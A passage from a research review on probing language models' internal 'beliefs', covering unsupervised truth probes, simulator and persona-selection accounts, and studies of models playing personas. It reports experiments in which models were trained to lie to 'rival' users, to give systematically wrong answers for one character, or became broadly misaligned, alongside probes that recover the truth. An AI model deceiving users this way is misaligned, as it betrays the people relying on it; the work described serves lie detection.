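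This test has some of the same weaknesses as the one with Alice. The professor's number appears in one of the solutions, so a method could follow him by matching numbers. A professor's answer is also ordinary evidence about a maths problem, and the model could not know that this professor was right only half the time. Accuracy fell for prompting methods as well as probes, so the fall is not evidence that the probes were reading something different from the model's output.

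The second test, which is closer to an opinion question, used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. One prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and the other asked whether it was factually correct. When the prompt asked about politics, the scores from every method matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When it asked about factual correctness, the scores from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better.

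Even a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, fitted political leaning better than correctness. Its training data was not political, so it gave no indication of this result. The finding is only relative, because a method's scores can fit leaning better than correctness without fitting either closely.

A statement's political leaning is not necessarily anyone's view of whether the statement is true. The probes may have detected which party would make such a claim, or they may have followed a partisan who accepts one side's claims. A researcher could separate these two explanations by adding statements that sound left-wing but that most people on the left reject. The difference matters for a question about two research methods, for example, because a probe might detect which group of researchers usually praises method A without detecting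 any assessment of the method.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to remove distractions such as the random word "Banana". They first average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. The halves differ in whether the answer is correct, so that difference should roughly cancel in the average, while the random word appears in both and remains. They then use a clustering algorithm to group the questions by these averages. Finally, they normalise the "positive" and "negative" halves separately within each cluster, instead of over the whole dataset.

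The combined activation from the banana experiment shows why this can work. Suppose it is −3 on the "positive" half and 3 on the "negative" half of every banana question, and the reverse on every shed question. Over the whole dataset, the "positive" and "negative" halves each average 0, so ordinary normalisation changes nothing. Within the banana cluster, the "positive" halves average −3 and the "negative" halves average 3, and the reverse is true within the shed cluster. Subtracting each cluster's averages leaves 0 everywhere, so the probe can no longer use the random word.

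| Test on Mistral-7B | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

These percentages measure accuracy on the review's actual sentiment. Cluster normalisation helped a lot with random words, but with Alice's opinion it helped CCS and hardly changed PCA. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral, so their low starting accuracy in her test doesn't mean that they were following her. Most were near chance on the reviews and didn't predict her opinion either. On several other models she often distracted the probes, though less than in the original experiment. The method generally improved the probes, but in the Alice test it made those on Phi-2, a small Microsoft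 model, worse. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to the maths problems with the professor's answer, it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

Cluster normalisation is unlikely to remove a persona's view. It removes Alice's opinion because that opinion is the same for every question in a cluster. A persona in the system prompt accepts some claims and rejects others, as the default assistant does, so the persona's view would remain after normalisation, as the assistant's does. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge.

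On opinion questions, cluster normalisation could remove the view that the researcher wants. Ordinary normalisation already removes a view that answers "yes" to every claim in the training set, and cluster normalisation does the same within each cluster, such as one that contains only claims in favour of labour unions. Researchers would therefore have to balance the claims on each topic, not just across the whole set.

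### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one followed the truth. They summed the weighted scores of 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the leading ones from PCA. In one version, each new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes from cancelling each other out, but also favours whatever feature most of them follow.

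The other version sets the weights using labelled number comparisons. It computes each probe's AUROC on them, subtracts 0.5, divides by 0.1 and takes the exponential, then scales the weights to add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets a weight of e⁴ before scaling and one with 0.6 gets e¹, so the better probe counts about 20 times as much.

The second remedy trains a single probe on both hard, unlabelled questions and easy, labelled ones. Its loss is a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled questions and the ordinary supervised loss on the labelled ones. The unlabelled questions are meant to bring out features that matter for the hard task, while the labels rule out features unrelated to truth.

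Both remedies improved on the older methods sometimes but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues report that the PCA ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but failed on a set of online comments. The prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, but the scores fitted toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

Labels for easy number comparisons can keep a probe from reading a feature such as political leaning on opinion questions, if that feature doesn't predict the answers to the comparisons. But these labels can't determine whether the probe reads the view of the model, the persona, the consensus or the user, because all four agree on number comparisons.

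### Internal coherence maximisation

In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues proposed a different method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM uses a pretrained model's output probabilities, rather than a probe trained on activations, to search for a set of true/false labels. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on these labels, and could also use them to train an ordinary supervised probe. Wen and colleagues accept the criticism that many features satisfy simple consistency conditions, and they add a requirement they call mutual predictability.

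A set of labels is mutually predictable if the model can guess each label after seeing all the others. For a dataset D with questions xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D),

where P is the probability the model gives to the label, I(D) counts contradictions between labels and α sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction would be calling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. Wen and colleagues begin with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

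The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues. This lets the search accept a worse set of labels early on to reach a better one later.

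ICM did much better than CCS. Training on its labels matched training on the correct ones for TruthfulQA and for checking maths solutions, and beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. When Wen and colleagues started ICM from labels that were all wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. This is an advantage over CCS, which can't tell a probe from its reverse. ICM has this advantage because its labels are the words "True" and "False", and a pretrained model has already learned how people use those words.

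The consistency term seems to matter less than mutual predictability. Removing the consistency term made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, but in the comparison of replies, the search then nearly always gave every example the same label.

Mutual predictability should rule out many arbitrary labellings. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that mentioning the sun mattered. By the same reasoning, ICM is unlikely to produce labels that match the views of an eccentric whom the prompt does not mention.

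A familiar persona is a more serious problem, because ICM can score its answers above the correct ones. As an invented example, take four disputed claims. The model assigns each correct label a probability of 0.8 when given the other three, and assigns each of a typical partisan's answers 0.95 when given the partisan's other three. Using natural logarithms, the correct labels score 50 × 4 × log 0.8 ≈ −44.6, and the partisan's answers score 50 × 4 × log 0.95 ≈ −10.3. Neither set contains a contradiction that would lower its score, so ICM chooses the partisan's answers. Stereotyped opinions score well because they are easy to predict, and the score rewards labels that the model can predict confidently.

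The TruthfulQA result is some evidence on the other side. ICM could have labelled those questions according to popular belief, but it mostly found the correct labels, at least with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. However, the model may have predicted the correct answers more confidently than the popular mistakes, so the result is only weak evidence about claims where the model has no firm answer. The comparison of replies can't distinguish correct answers from popular belief, because its "correct" labels come from a majority vote among four people.

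Wen and colleagues did not compare the true labels with the answers of a coherent persona. A direct test would use claims on which the two differ, compute U for both sets of labels, and run the search from many random starts to see which labels it reaches. The closest evidence comes from bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. This method uses less compute than ICM and often produces labels about as accurate. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, it ended up labelling every liberal answer as correct.

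## Whether a model that simulates many speakers has a view of its own

A researcher who wants a probe to read a model's own view assumes that the model has one, which isn't obvious. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, and with a suitable prompt it can write like almost any of them. On opinion questions, it may represent only these speakers' views and have none of its own.

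### The simulator account

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes a language model, which is the simulator, from the characters in its text, which are simulacra. The laws of physics have no goals, though they govern people with opposite goals, as well as rocks, and janus thinks a model relates to its characters in much the same way. The essay also compares the model to a politician who has no convictions and can argue for either party.

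The account applies most directly to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Predicting what people write includes predicting their mistakes, so training rewards realism even where it conflicts with correctness. janus still thinks such a model stores a vast amount of knowledge. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, depend on facts about the world and not on anybody's goals, so learning those facts improves prediction. The essay therefore gives better reasons to doubt that a model has its own goals than that it has its own information.

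Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a similar idea on an invented encyclopaedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

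Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, even though the network had no consistent view of its own. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

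Andreas concludes that if the people who wrote the training text have incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models in context. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim, because nothing in the invented encyclopaedia depended on which authors were right. In real text, facts often affect what comes next.

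Product reviews are closer to an opinion question. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its activations predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive, and fixing that activation at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The activation represents what the reviewer thinks. Its accuracy and its effect on the output don't make it the network's own opinion of the product.

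Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that there is any authentic voice behind the characters a model plays. In a game of twenty questions, they argue, a model that has agreed to think of an object doesn't choose one, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Its character isn't fixed at the start either, and each exchange narrows the range of characters it could be playing. In their account, a conversation with the simulator is "role-play all the way down", and the simulator itself has no beliefs.

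Regenerating the reply is also a useful check on opinions, and the test for default belief relies on it. But identical answers don't show that the model had settled on a view before the conversation. A leading prompt can leave only one plausible opinion, just as only one object may fit the earlier answers late in a game of twenty questions. A researcher should therefore vary the wording and the preceding conversation as well as the random seed.

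Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models. They also take no position on whether a model contains explicit representations of its characters, which a probe would have to detect.

### How post-training chooses a speaker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies these ideas to chat models. On this account, a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters. Post-training, in which developers reward some replies and discourage others, then refines one character, the Assistant, which speaks by default.

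Formally, the persona selection model treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers reward reply y to prompt x, personas that would have given y become more probable. This resembles Bayes's rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out giving equal probability to an Assistant persona that objects to zoos and one that doesn't. Developers never mention zoos, but they reward a kind remark about farm animals. The objector would make this remark with probability 0.6 and the other persona with probability 0.2. One such example raises the objector's probability to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and a second, similar one raises it to 0.9. The Assistant now probably opposes zoos, although nobody intended to train that opinion.

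Real models can pick up beliefs in a similar way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states.

After post-training, the model still has a distribution over possible Assistant characters, and the conversation affects which one it simulates. Under the persona selection model, the Assistant need not be coherent across contexts. Marks and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs and values to this character, but are more cautious about attributing them to the network.

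They leave open whether anything besides the personas has goals. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Intermediate views include one in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. If the operating system view is right, there is no other opinion to find beneath the personas. The shoggoth view allows for one, though it needn't resemble any opinion a person would recognise.

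### Three positions and what a probe would find

There are at least three positions on whether a model has a view of its own. The speakers-only position is that the model has no view beyond those of the speakers it simulates. The assistant position is that the default assistant's view counts as the model's. The shared-estimate position is that the model first estimates the facts independently of who is speaking, and that later layers adjust this estimate to the speaker.

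A simple formula makes the shared-estimate position easier to test:

score = σ(e(claim) + a × b(claim, speaker)).

Here e is the shared estimate, b is a speaker's departure from it, and a rises from 0 in the middle layers to 1 in the last ones. If e is −3 for a false claim and b is 5 for a speaker who believes it, a probe would read σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 in the middle layers and σ(2) ≈ 0.88 in the last ones. Under the speakers-only position, e is 0 for every claim, so a probe would read about 0.5 until the layers where the speaker's view appears.

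Suppose a chat model plays a Victorian factory owner. He believes that an aether carries light, that shorter working weeks reduce output per hour, and that zoos are fine. The default assistant disagrees with him on all three points. The table shows what each position predicts a probe will read during the role-play. The prediction for the assistant position also assumes that the assistant's view persists while the model plays someone else.

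| Claim | Speakers only | Assistant's view persists | Shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aether carries light | true | false | false in middle layers, true in late ones |
| A four-day week raises output per hour | false | true | the same uncertain score for all speakers in middle layers, false in late ones |
| Keeping animals in zoos is wrong | false | true | no clear prediction in middle layers, false in late ones |

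The factual claim is a good test of the speakers-only position. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play prompts change what a model says much more than they change its truth-probe scores, which is evidence against that position on factual questions. The claim doesn't help to choose between the other two positions, because the assistant and a good estimate of the facts would both reject the aether.

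The disputed claim can distinguish the shared estimate from the assistant's view if the assistant is more confident than the evidence warrants. For example, the assistant might firmly support the four-day week while a probe of the middle layers scores the claim near 0.6 under every persona. For the value claim, it is unclear what a shared estimate would be an estimate of.

The assistant position is partly a decision about what to call the model's view, so this experiment can't fully refute it. Even if a probe followed the factory owner on all three claims and returned to the assistant's answers when the role-play ended, someone could still call the assistant's answers the model's own. But a probe for the model's view should at least match the answers the assistant gives repeatedly when the prompt sets no role.

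### Is there one agent whose knowledge a probe could read?

An online discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues was mainly about this disagreement. One critic objected that training makes a base model a simulator of the processes by which humans produce text, so a probe can find only human simulators in it. The critic thought the nearest thing to hidden knowledge would be a kind of average of human opinion, before the model adds the biases of a particular sort of writer, and suggested looking for it about halfway through the layers.

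The critic expected post-training to narrow the distribution of speakers but still not produce a single agent. The narrower distribution might include both helpful assistants and their opposites, which some jailbreaks bring out. Marks and colleagues also describe a distribution of Assistants, so a question about what "the agent" knows may have several answers for one model.

Farquhar and colleagues agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation of their experiments, but expected simulated knowledge to be a problem in those models too. They also noted that simulated entities need not be human and may include fictional beings, other AI systems, or the combined judgment of several writers, editors and reviewers. A very capable model might even represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the question being tested, because imagining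 being wrong is a useful way to reason. A probe that tracked this agent's beliefs would pass every check on other questions.

Farquhar and colleagues thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. Direct evidence of such a difference would have made them more optimistic about unsupervised probes.

Another participant argued that predicting text should teach a model to represent reality separately from what speakers believe. Suppose the children in a story go to the kitchen for cookies that their father has already eaten. They all believe the cookies are there, but the story will probably continue with an empty plate. It is also simpler to learn one account of reality and store each story as a few departures from it than to learn every fictional world from scratch.

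This is a strong argument for a shared estimate of ordinary facts. Andreas gives an example from GPT-3 in which a character who has never seen the demonstration predicts that a bowling ball will fall faster than a leaf in a vacuum. The model then generates a correction and an explanation. It must have represented the correct physics in some form as well as the character's mistake, although someone who holds the speakers-only position could attribute the correction to a simulated narrator.

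The same two explanations apply to prompts that improve a model's answers. Andreas reports that on TruthfulQA, the prompt about Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model must already have had the additional correct answers, either as its own estimate of the facts or as knowledge of what a professor would say.

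The critic later replaced "average" with something closer to Bayesian reasoning, which can give different probabilities. In the invented encyclopaedia, suppose A-type authors believe that elephants are large, B-type authors believe that they are small, and O-type authors believe both. Two of the three types accept each claim, so average opinion gives each a probability of 2/3, and the two add up to 4/3. A reasoner who noticed that O-type authors contradict themselves would ignore them and give each claim 1/2. This estimate is at least coherent, although only evidence about elephants could improve it.

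### A shared estimate when there is no fact to estimate

The argument from the cookies depends on evidence eventually showing that a mistaken speaker was wrong. This sometimes happens with the four-day week, as when a company runs a trial and a later document reports whether output per hour rose or fell. Training therefore somewhat favors a model that estimates the effect of shorter weeks separately from what managers and unions say about them. The evidence is scarcer and more mixed than it is for the aether, so a good estimate should be less certain.

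No later event shows that keeping animals in zoos is wrong the way an empty plate shows that the cookies are gone. Even if there are moral facts, they affect text mainly through what people write about them. Estimating what people think about zoos would help a model predict that text, but it is much less clear that the model would gain anything by also estimating whether those people are right.

In stories, cruel characters often come to a bad end and narrators tend to approve of kindness. A model could learn a general moral outlook from these patterns and apply it before adjusting for the speaker. But this outlook would come from writers' conventions, so a probe that read it would be reading something close to perceived consensus.

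Suppose a researcher scores the claim about zoos under 20 personas and finds a common component. Any set of scores has an average, so the researcher could always call that average e and each persona's difference from it b, whether or not the model computes a shared estimate. Better evidence would be a middle layer where the score is already informative but barely changes with the persona. The researcher should then alter that representation and check whether every persona's answer shifts. Even if they all did, the shared quantity could be either a moral judgment or a record of majority opinion.

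A shared estimate is therefore quite plausible for facts, reasonable for disputed empirical claims, and doubtful for pure questions of value. Many disputes mix empirical claims with questions of value. Whether zoos are wrong, for example, depends on how much the animals suffer, which is partly a factual matter, and on how much their suffering counts, which is not. A model could have a shared estimate of the suffering without having one of whether zoos are wrong.

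### When a representation counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann dispute the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, so whether a particular model tracks it is an empirical question. They did not conclude that models lack beliefs just because early probes failed.

In later work, the two philosophers proposed four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. Accuracy requires it to be mostly right on subjects the model can be expected to know about. Coherence requires it to respect logical relations, so that a claim and its denial don't both score high. Uniformity requires it to work the same way across subjects. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on it when producing output.

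These standards are harder to apply to opinion questions, which have no answer key. A researcher can measure accuracy only on factual questions and hope that the result carries over. Uniformity is especially important here, because a direction that represents truth for claims about cities may represent political leaning for claims about taxes. Researchers can still test coherence and use without an answer key.

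However, a representation can meet the standards without being the model's own belief. The activation in the review network clearly passes the test of use, since changing it changes the output, but it represents the reviewer's attitude. A representation of a well-informed persona's view could meet all four standards. The standards help a researcher decide whether a representation is belief-like, but the researcher needs separate evidence about whose belief it is.

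In a comment on GPT-3 that janus quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers compared the model to a chameleon, or to an engine that can drive many agents, and suggested that we should perhaps assess those agents for agency and consciousness. Sturgeon and colleagues credit his 2025 work with sharpening the distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. Given this distinction, the fact that the assistant is a character doesn't settle whether the model has a view of its own, because post-training might have turned a role it merely played into one it has realised.

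Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and two behavioural tests, and do not claim that models literally hold beliefs. One test challenges a statement by telling the model that many experts disagree, and the other checks whether the model later reasons from the statement. Both tests work without an answer key. On an opinion question, though, deferring to experts may be sensible, so the second test is probably more informative. For example, if an assistant says zoos are wrong but then willingly plans a new one, it has not adopted that opinion very deeply.

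### The dispute over default belief

The reasons for treating default belief as the model's own view are mainly practical. Users of a chat model usually talk to the default assistant, and its stated views can help predict what it will recommend. Researchers can also measure these views by repeated sampling, which they can't do for a hypothetical opinion underlying all personas.

Some evidence suggests that the assistant's attitudes also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem that the model likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that the assistant prefers,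 whereas its base model was usually close to even.

A preference that also affects the user's half of the conversation seems to be more than part of the assistant role. But Marks and colleagues point out that the network may have just made the assistant's traits more likely in all its text, or learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. The result is also about preferences between tasks, and opinions about zoos or research methods may behave differently.

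One argument against equating the model's view with the default assistant's is that the assistant is not always stable. Marks and colleagues report that, in one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 first denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirmed it. They attribute this to a conflict between a habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions and the assistant's general competence. If habits like that can override arithmetic, they could also produce a consistent answer to an opinion question without reflecting any opinion.

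Even a consistent and sincere assistant may not express everything the model represents. In an invented case from the same paper, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob isn't lying, and his ignorance would pass the test for default belief, but the model still has Alice's information. If something similar happened with a disputed claim, the assistant's sincere answer could leave out evidence that the model would use when speaking as someone else.

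Training an assistant to be neutral also makes it harder to tell whether it has an opinion. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an assistant not to claim moral status, the model may infer that the assistant believes it has moral status and is lying about it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that always declines to take sides on abortion might have no opinion, or the model might represent it as having one and concealing it. Repeated sampling would give the same refusal in both cases. The definition of default belief excludes answers that the assistant has an incentive to falsify, but a researcher can't easily tell whether training has created such an incentive.

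On factual questions, the information in the model seems a better candidate for its own view than what any one persona says, because the model can contain more information than that persona expresses. On questions of value, the best candidate is probably the assistant's settled stance, but that stance belongs to a character that developers shaped. If a probe's output matches the stance, that is good evidence of what the assistant normally thinks, but much weaker evidence that the network holds an opinion independently of the assistant.

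## Supervised truth probes when the model plays a persona with false beliefs

Supervised probes have an advantage over CCS because the researcher chooses the labels. But the labels usually come from simple facts, and a true answer to a simple question has several other properties. If a chat model is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, "yes" is true, but it is also the default belief, the more probable answer, and the answer that fits the model's honesty training. A probe that learned any of these properties would score perfectly.

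A persona with false beliefs separates some of the properties a truth probe might track. When the model plays a flat-earther, "the Earth is a globe" is still true and still the model's default belief, but it is now the less probable answer and breaks the instruction to stay in character. Unlike a dispute about zoos, the question has a right answer, so the researcher can check which property the probe tracked.

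### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

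In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. They note that the training labels match both the correct answer and the model's output, which differ only when Bob appears. On questions where the two characters disagree, a probe that tracks the correct answer would have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the model's output would have an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. The results were less predictable in later layers.

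To summarise this, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his own contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. With a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% gives an AUROC of about 0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

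CCS did worse, and its result depended on the questions used for training. It recovered 54% on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% after training on all the questions, including Bob's. One would expect this if CCS picks up whichever view is salient in its training data.

The results for supervised probes are encouraging, and they fit the idea that a model first estimates the facts and then adjusts to the speaker in later layers. But Bob is a very simple persona whose mistakes follow mechanical rules. The model learned those rules through a small weight update, after it had learned arithmetic from a huge amount of text. A model learns a flat-earther's outlook from the same text as its facts, so the two may be harder to separate. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes trained on Bob's labels in his contexts did not simply switch to tracking the model's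 output in Alice's contexts. The model therefore seems to represent Bob's answers separately in both contexts, and a probe trained on his labels can read them.

### When two labels are the same label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the ambiguity in a game simple enough to work through completely. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite.

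| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on allies, the labels for "secret bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so logistic regression returns the same weights for the truth probe and the prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the positives and negatives turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a:

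AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

On rival trials, a probe that scores 0.2 as a truth detector scores 0.8 as a detector of the prescribed answer, with the same weights.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, until it lied to rivals in every evaluated trial. The true bit was still recoverable from the final layer on rival trials, where a probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on allies averaged 0.006 on the same activations. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how much separating the labels helped.

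Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it, so Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of user was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain as copying from the prompt. This result does not show that the model uses the information, and adding the recovered direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

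A probe trained only on examples where the truth and the prescribed answer agree doesn't necessarily follow the prescribed answer when they differ. In one training run, Llama 3.1 8B learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probe trained on allies still had an AUROC of 0.815 for the truth. Small changes to the prompt can also affect what a probe follows. Jayabahu wrote 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals and compared probes refitted to each variant with a single probe from a reference prompt. On one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Perfect accuracy on ally trials, where the labels agree, therefore didn't predict how the probes would perform on rival trials, where the labels differ. A researcher who moves from easy facts to opinion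 questions faces the same problem, but has no answer key that would reveal a score like 0.080.

### Claims that Darwin would have believed

Sturgeon and colleagues tested beliefs more substantial than a secret bit, using 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared 120 false claims the persona would have believed with 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. A probe that follows only the truth should score both sets alike, while a probe that follows the persona should score the first set higher. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the main model and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B.

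They induced the personas in four ways. The two lightest were a system prompt and a series of biographical questions and answers placed before the test. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training went further by teaching the model to reply in line with a written account of the persona's worldview, then training it on descriptions of itself as that persona. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

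The results use two scales. One is a protection gap in uncalibrated probe scores:

gap = change for claims the persona would believe − change for claims it would reject

With a system prompt, scores at layer 30 of Llama fell by 0.91 for the believed claims and by 1.88 for the rejected ones, so the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. Role-play lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including plain facts, but lowered those of the persona's beliefs least, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the probe started to score the aether as real. At layer 56 the gap was 0.86 for system prompts and 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

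Only part of Llama's gap is specific to the persona. In the test with biographical questions, its gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with the persona's own biography, 0.67 with facts from other personas' biographies, and about 0.33 with encyclopaedia facts. Llama's probe seems to have responded largely to a general biographical or historical setting. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

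The other scale makes different models comparable by setting the average false statement to 0 and the average true one to 1:

calibrated score = (score − average of false statements) / (average of true statements − average of false statements)

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim with a raw score of −1 has a rescaled score of (−1 + 2)/5 = 0.2. A "lift" is a rise on this scale. The table lists the lifts for Llama and how often the model maintained a false claim when told that many experts disagree.

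| Training | Lift | Claims behind the lift | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Persona's beliefs, before and after training | 14% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Persona's beliefs compared with claims it would reject | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 56% |

These lifts are on the same scale but were calculated differently. The figure for character training is a difference between two sets of claims at layer 30, and the same difference at layer 56 is +0.201. The layer 56 value is probably more trustworthy, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that a Llama probe trained on plain text fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 when the statements appeared in chat format. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and concerns a different subject.

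The defence rates need similar care. The misaligned model's 56% rate covers 390 false claims from 13 categories, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores hardly moved. The model defended claims in all the categories at high rates, so the rate is little evidence about the claims whose probe scores rose most. The rate for character training is more specific to the persona, as the model defended 62% of the claims the persona would have believed but 13.5% of those the persona would have rejected. Persona fine-tuning produced models that often withdrew a claim without leaving the role, much as an actor might.

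Character training also lowered Llama's probe scores for modern truths that the persona's era rejected, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Prompts, biographies and persona fine-tuning did not significantly lower the scores of such truths. On factual claims, then, a truth probe's scores mostly reflect the model's default beliefs under these lighter methods, and move part of the way towards the persona's beliefs after character training.

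Persona fine-tuning raised the score of the persona's beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43 on the calibrated scale. That is not far below the midpoint, while truths that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86 after fine-tuning. Without a persona, believed and rejected claims also had nearly the same scores. Most of the 0.43 therefore reflects how the probe treats this sort of claim, and very little reflects the persona.

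The activations also contain information about the persona's view, but apparently along a different direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the claims the persona believes from those it rejects, with 95.2% accuracy. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of the truth probe was −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This probe may be detecting whether a claim sounds like an outdated theory, rather than whether Darwin would accept it. Even so, the model seems to represent whether the persona would agree with a claim separately from whether the claim is true, at least for historical facts.

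### Putting both answers after the same persona prompt

In that study, another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the false claims, and the researchers placed them in the user's half of the conversation. Rescoring them in the tested model's half made no significant difference, but Claude had still written them. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected answers that models produced in character. Their 15 personas include a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The prompts describe the persona without listing its beliefs about the test questions.

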